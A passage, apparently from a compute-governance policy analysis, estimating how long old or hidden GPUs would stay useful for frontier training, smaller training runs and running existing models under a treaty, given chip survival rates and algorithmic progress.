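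| Keeping up with the largest training runs, if growth stops | 8 to 28 years |
| Training smaller models | 8 to 28 years |
| Running an existing model on one card | At least 19 years |

The figures above about ten years are extrapolations, because hardly any records cover GPUs that old.

The computing used in the largest frontier training runs has been growing fivefold a year. An owner whose cluster could match the largest run today would, without expanding it, have only a tenth of the necessary computing after 14 to 16 months. Buying more old chips would help for a while. Developers have typically kept using a chip design for frontier training until about four years after its release, which gives the upper end of the range for how long unrestricted chips would matter.

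Data-centre records lead to a similar result. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, with about equal contributions from adding chips and using faster ones. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a more recent doubling time of seven months for the largest single site. If the owner of that site stopped buying chips, it would have 2% to 5% of the record capacity after three years.

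An owner who has fallen behind the largest developers can still do what they did earlier. Suppose a state has hidden 10,000 H100s, the smallest number that satellites can reliably detect. Running at half their peak speed, the chips would take 3.2 years to match the computation used to train Grok 4. If the state first waited three years, while algorithms became three times as efficient each year (a = 3) and 90% of the chips survived each year (s = 0.9), the remaining chips could train an equally good model in about 59 days. If algorithms did not improve (a = 1), they would need 4.4 years. In this example, how well a treaty stopped algorithmic research would matter more than how quickly the chips failed.

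**Smaller training.** The university laboratory with 64 older GPUs needs about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations, the level at which the draft treaty's supervision begins. It could still do so within a year if only 5% of its capacity, or about three GPUs, remained. The laboratory would therefore keep this ability for eight to 28 years, even without algorithmic progress. Three GPUs would together have 96 gigabytes of memory, enough to train a model with a few billion parameters.

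With a = 3, a result that takes the same laboratory five years today (10^24 operations) would, after four years of progress and GPU failures, take the surviving GPUs 34 days if s = 0.9, or 94 days if s = 0.7. For smaller models, waiting for old chips to become irrelevant therefore looks like a poor plan unless research also stops.

For running existing models, the relevant measure is the number of working cards, because an old card that still works runs a model as fast as it did on the day its owner downloaded it. A ruler would have to wait a very long time for that number to become small. Ten million cards would fall to 10,000 after 19 years if 70% survived each year (s = 0.7), and after 66 years if 90% did (s = 0.9). The longer figure is hardly believable for electronics, even with the lighter use that cards get in homes.

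Even the shorter figure may be too low, because many ordinary PCs and phones can also run a small model. At 4 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 4 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of most recent laptops.
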